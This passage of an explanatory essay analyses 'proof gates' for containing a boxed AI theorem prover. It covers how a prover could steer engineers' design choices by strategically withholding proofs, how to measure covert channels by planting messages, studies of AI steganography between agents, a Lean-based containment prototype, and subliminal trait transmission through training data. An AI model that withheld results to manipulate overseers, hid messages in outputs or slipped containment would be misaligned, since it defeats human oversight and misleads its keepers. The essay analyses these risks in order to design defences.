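This reasoning is correct if the prover delivers every proof it finds. If it found a proof for B and withheld it, the engineers now give five-to-one odds that B has no proof, even though nothing they received through the gate was false. This takes only one refusal, which carries at most one bit.

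Silence has a stronger effect when people think the prover is more capable. If they believed it found half of all existing proofs, their belief in B's lemma would fall only to 33 per cent. If they believed it found 95 per cent of them, their belief in the lemma would fall to about 5 per cent, and if they believed it found 99 per cent, to 1 per cent.

In the economic models, suspicion hurts the sender, because a seller wants buyers to think well of the product. But a prover may want people to think badly of design B, and then their suspicion of B helps the prover. Such a prover would gain nothing by revealing the proof, so Grossman's argument doesn't imply that it will.

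The engineers can partly protect themselves by suspecting the prover instead of the design. If they thought it withheld half the proofs it found for designs like B, it would return no proof for 80 of the 100 lemmas, 30 of which would have one, so their confidence in B's lemma would fall only to 37.5 per cent. If they were sure that it would never deliver a proof for B, they would learn nothing from its silence and stay at 50 per cent. But they would still build A, because they would be certain of A's lemma and only 50 per cent confident in B's. The prover can therefore steer their choice even if they interpret its silence perfectly.

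Receivers can sometimes tell that a sender has withheld information. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors hear bad news from another source and the manager then reveals that things aren't so bad, he must have been withholding information. Similarly, if the engineers dropped design A for some other reason and a proof for B arrived an hour later, they would have reason to suspect that the prover had been withholding it. A prover that preferred no plant to design B would not arouse this suspicion, because it would continue to withhold the proof.

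### Decision rules and what they cost

#### Drawing no conclusion from silence

The engineers could treat a missing proof as no evidence and keep their belief in B's lemma at 50 per cent. This removes the false impression that a refusal creates, but it wastes information if the prover is honest. If they gave the 60 unproved lemmas to human experts who can prove any provable lemma, they would expect half the attempts to succeed, but only one in six would.

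The rule is also hard to follow. Milgrom considered a buyer who resolves to ignore everything the salesman reports, and rejected this as unreasonable because a buyer who acts in his own interest can't ignore relevant information. The same applies to an engineer who knows that a prover with an excellent record has failed on B. An organisation can make the rule easier to follow by not telling the people who judge B whether anyone submitted B's lemma. But then someone else has to track the submissions, and the people who judge B can't learn from an honest failure.

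Even if everyone follows the rule, the engineers will prefer the design with a proof. They have to change how they choose between designs to prevent the prover from exploiting that preference.

#### Fixing the rule before asking

As with a plan of questions, the engineers can commit to a decision rule before the prover sees either lemma. The rule determines how much the prover can still influence the decision. The table compares three rules, assuming that an honest prover independently has a 40 per cent chance of proving each lemma (half of such lemmas have a proof, and the prover finds 80 per cent of those).

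| Rule | What a prover with both proofs can bring about | Chance of a design if the prover is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Build A if the prover proves its lemma, otherwise build B if it proves that one | A, B or nothing | 64% |
| Pick a design by lot, ask only about that one, and stop if the answer is "no" | The picked design or nothing | 40% |
| Build only if the prover proves both lemmas, then pick a design by lot | A random design or nothing | 16% |

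Under the last rule, the prover can't favour either design, because it has to deliver both proofs before anyone draws lots. However, this rule leaves the engineers with no design 84 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent under the first rule. The middle rule leaves them without a design less often than the last rule does, but the prover can still choose to block a design.

Some economic results seem to show that fixing a rule in advance has no benefit. *Evidence games* (2017) finds that, under certain natural conditions, someone who sets a reward after seeing the evidence gets the same outcome as someone who commits to a reward policy beforehand. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) likewise shows that commitment is unnecessary in a class of problems where several people hold evidence.

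These results don't settle the matter for a boxed AI. A person who decides afterwards has to interpret what the sender left out, which requires a good idea of what the sender wants. The keepers don't know what their AI wants, but under a fixed rule they can list, without guessing its aims, everything the AI could bring about.

A fixed rule makes the engineers less flexible, but they can still respond to news from other sources, such as a test on a model plant that shows A leaks.

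#### Accepting every outcome in advance

The engineers should ask their question only if they would accept any of the three outcomes (A, B or no plant), even if an enemy had chosen it. They would have to review both designs for dangers that the lemmas don't cover, such as a valve that isn't in the specification.

This limits harm directly, as Schroeder de Witt recommends. Suppose both designs pass the review, but A would cost £3 million more than B to run over its lifetime. The prover can then cost the engineers at most £3 million by steering them from B to A, however it uses its bits. It could also leave them with no plant, so they have to accept that loss as well.

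The number of possible actions matters more here than the number of possible outputs. If the only decision is whether to switch the plant on, people need to judge just two outcomes, even after a hundred verdicts.

Allowing only questions whose possible answers are all acceptable requires extra review, including reviews of designs that nobody will build. The questions this rules out may include some of the most valuable ones. For example, a proof that a widely used cipher is weak would help its users replace it, but it would also encourage thieves to look for a way in.

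The engineers can also make commitments only about their own actions. If the gate's verdicts are public, competitors, governments and other AI systems will act on them by their own rules, in ways the engineers' review doesn't cover. To keep the outcomes within what they have judged acceptable, the engineers have to restrict who sees a verdict, so fewer people can benefit from the theorem.

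## How to test a gate, and what experiments have found so far

Counting the outputs a gate's rules allow gives an upper limit on how much information it can leak, but only if the gate works as its designer believes. A bug in the rewriting program may let through two versions of one proof, or the designer may have overlooked a channel. People can look for such mistakes by trying to send a message through the gate themselves. The amount of information they get through is a lower limit on what the gate can leak.

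### Planting a message

A trial has four steps:

1. The testers draw a message at random, for example one of 1,024 numbers.
2. They give it to a cooperating prover, which writes a valid proof that encodes the message. This prover can be an AI that follows instructions, or an ordinary program that changes the names, order and padding of a finished proof.
3. The gate processes the proof as usual.
4. A decoder that knows the code tries to name the message. It sees only what a recipient would see, including when the output arrives.

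The boxed AI is unsuitable as the prover in this test, because it could make the gate look safe by sending nothing. The testers also need a control, in which they draw a message but don't give it to the prover. If the decoder still does better than chance, the message is reaching it by some path outside the gate, and the trial is invalid.

A gate with N possible outputs can make a correct guess at most N times as likely. So if the decoder names the right one of 1,024 messages a quarter of the time over many trials, N must be at least 256, and the gate can carry at least 8 bits. If the designer had counted only nine outputs (eight proof routes plus silence), or 3.2 bits, this result would show that the count was wrong, and the testers could then find out which differences the decoder had used.

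The lower limit will usually be well below the upper one. In the earlier worked example, the lower limit was about 157 bits and the upper limit, for a file of at most 8,000 bytes, was about 64,000 bits. A trial that recovered all 157 bits would show only that the capacity is at least that large. Part of the gap isn't real capacity, because most 8,000-byte files aren't valid proofs of the theorem. The rest may be room for hiding methods that nobody has tried. The trial can't show how large each part is, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to use the upper limit.

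### Why a failed decoder proves little

A decoder may fail only because the trial was too small. If the message is a single bit, getting 55 of 100 right could easily be luck, but getting 5,500 of 10,000 right almost certainly isn't, even though the success rate is the same. Tailor notes that the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the decoder's advantage, so an advantage half as large takes four times as many trials to detect.

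More trials don't help if the testers tried the wrong code. A boxed AI might think of a better one, or use a key that the recipient has and the testers don't.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for hidden messages that doesn't require testers to know the code. The test compares two agents of similar ability, one that may know the code and a trusted one that doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the message. Suppose a released proof raises the first agent's score by 20 percentage points and the second's by 5. The 15-point difference suggests that three-quarters of the first agent's gain came from information hidden from the second. The paper also cites several studies in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text after researchers prompted or trained them to.

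For a boxed prover, the first agent could be another copy of the same AI in a separate box. This test can also miss a message, because the copy could pretend not to understand it or the task might not call for the information in it. For example, if an agent reads a proof and learns which bank has a software flaw, it will do no better on a geometry test.

### A gate for messages between AI agents

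Tailor tested a gate that puts agents' messages in a fixed format and admits them only if a verifier confirms they follow the rules. A decoder then tries to work out something the sender knows and wants to signal. The decoder's *advantage* is how much more often it is right than if it always guessed the most likely answer.

In the strictest setting, the decoder's advantage was 0.0000. In tests with small open models and a wider range of tasks, it was about 0.02 for summaries and 0.04 for group decisions, but 0.35 for negotiation and planning. Tailor attributes the weaker results to tasks that leave more choices open. This fits the rule that a free choice among M acceptable plans can carry log₂ M bits.

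The zero is only weak evidence for the verifier, because in a separate comparison a simpler system that enforced a fixed format without proofs also scored 0.000, while unrestricted messages scored 0.315. In another test, a program searched for good signalling strategies and reached an advantage of at most 0.05. But a different estimate put the worst-case leak in that test at 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), the most that a free choice among six messages can carry.

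Tailor also derives an upper limit by adding up what the restricted content can carry and an allowance for each channel that the verifier doesn't fully control, such as timing. The limit holds only if the allowances are large enough, which the designer has to justify separately.

When every message needed a proof of compliance, the median delay was 27.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent making the proof. That would be a nuisance in a conversation but would hardly matter for a gate that already makes recipients wait ten minutes. Tailor is the only author of this preprint. The experiments didn't involve theorem proving, so the figures may not carry over to messages that are themselves proofs.

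### A prototype box that uses Lean

Quinn Dougherty presented a prototype closer to a proof gate at *AI Safety Thursdays—Formal Containment*, an event in Toronto. The user writes two conditions in Lean, one for before a program runs and one for after. The AI writes the program in Imp, a very small programming language, and a Lean proof that if the first condition holds before the program runs, the second holds afterwards. The program may leave the box only if the proof is valid.

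Proving a program correct took the AI between 1.5 and 4.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as writing the program. According to *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), an attendee's notes, the prototype didn't work well with the best models of the time. That may no longer be a serious obstacle, since agents in 2026 have proved thousands of lemmas about software without human help.

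These figures measure cost, not leaks. The prototype releases a program that the AI wrote, so it doesn't limit hidden messages the way a verdict bit does. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a post that describes the same protocol, concedes that an arbitrarily capable superintelligence could probably still get out through side channels. It presents the box as a bet that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous.

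Nobody appears to have published a planted-message test on proofs in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (the new name of Coq). Aryal's statistics on OpenAI's proofs show where AI-written proofs differ from human ones, but they don't measure how many bits a decoder could recover. A first test could use an ordinary program, rather than a dangerous AI, to hide random messages in thousands of existing mathlib proofs. Testers could then measure how much of the messages survives each step of the rewriting into standard form.

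### Traits that spread through training data

Released proofs might affect a later AI that trains on them, even if it doesn't know a code or look for a message. The closest experiment is in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud and colleagues, Nature, 2026). Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría describe its design and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

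Cloud and colleagues first gave a *teacher* model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then produced number sequences, computer code and chains of thought that had nothing to do with the trait. Chains of thought are the step-by-step working a model writes on the way to an answer, and are the closest of the three to a proof. The researchers filtered out explicit and subtle references to the trait and trained a *student* model on the remaining data. As a control, they trained another student on data from a model without the trait.

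When the researchers then asked the students for their favourite animal, the first student tended to name the teacher's favourite more often than the control did. This effect is called *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues studied misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that number sequences produced the strongest effect.

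Van der Weijden and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and extended the experiment to actors and politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the model Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Other results were weaker or reversed. Qwen became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less effectively than numbers did, and another model, Ministral, was almost unaffected.

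In the same experiment, a simple statistical classifier failed as a decoder. It could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The student still picked up the preference, so anyone relying on the classifier would have wrongly declared the data clean.

A stricter format didn't help either. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected the effect to weaken if the teacher could use only one-digit numbers instead of numbers up to 999, but it generally became stronger. This doesn't contradict the capacity bound, because both formats can carry far more information than it takes to name an animal. Ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry about 100 bits, and ten single digits about 33. Over 10,000 sequences, that is about a million bits for the first format and 332,000 for the second.

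#### Shared base models and training methods

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. The base model can then act as a shared code, although nobody designed it as one. But the paper also cites recent work in which traits spread between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Choosing a recipient from another company therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

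Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication doesn't show whether the effect occurs without it. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

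Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the instructions given to a student before each question. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals under that instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent under one that called it Qwen. The effect is therefore an unreliable way to send a message, but it is also easy to miss. Anyone who trains a model on a prover's output and then tests it would have to use many different instructions, including those used in training.

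#### Training on correct proofs

A proof checker lets the prover choose among valid proofs, just as the filters in these experiments let the teacher choose its numbers. Correct proofs might therefore pass on a prover's traits to an AI that trains on them, even if the prover isn't trying to send anything. The danger would be greatest if the keepers used the proofs to train a new version of the same model, which is an obvious use for them.

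The experiments don't show that traits spread through formal proofs, because none of the data consisted of them. Formal proofs have to follow much stricter rules than a list of random numbers. Researchers also gave the teachers in the replication simple preferences in plain words, and nobody knows whether a trait such as a hidden hostile goal would spread as easily through Lean code.

Rewriting proofs in a standard form might help. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Rewriting a proof similarly replaces many of the details where a prover's habits could show, but it keeps the proof route.

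A defence that combines several sources of data is less promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a defence of this kind, which stops a trait from showing when only a minority of the datasets for a task carry it. A student can still learn the trait from a dataset that carries it, and there is only one dataset for theorems that only the boxed AI can prove.

Researchers could test whether proofs pass on traits by using a harmless one. A teacher model with a preference for owls could write Lean proofs of several thousand theorems, and a teacher without the preference could prove the same ones. One pair of students would train on the two sets of proofs as written, and another pair on the same proofs in standard form. If the owl preference spread in the first pair but not in the second, the wording that the gate removes must have carried it. If it spread in both,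 the proof routes or some remaining detail of the standard form must have carried it, and the keepers would have reason not to train any AI on the proofs.
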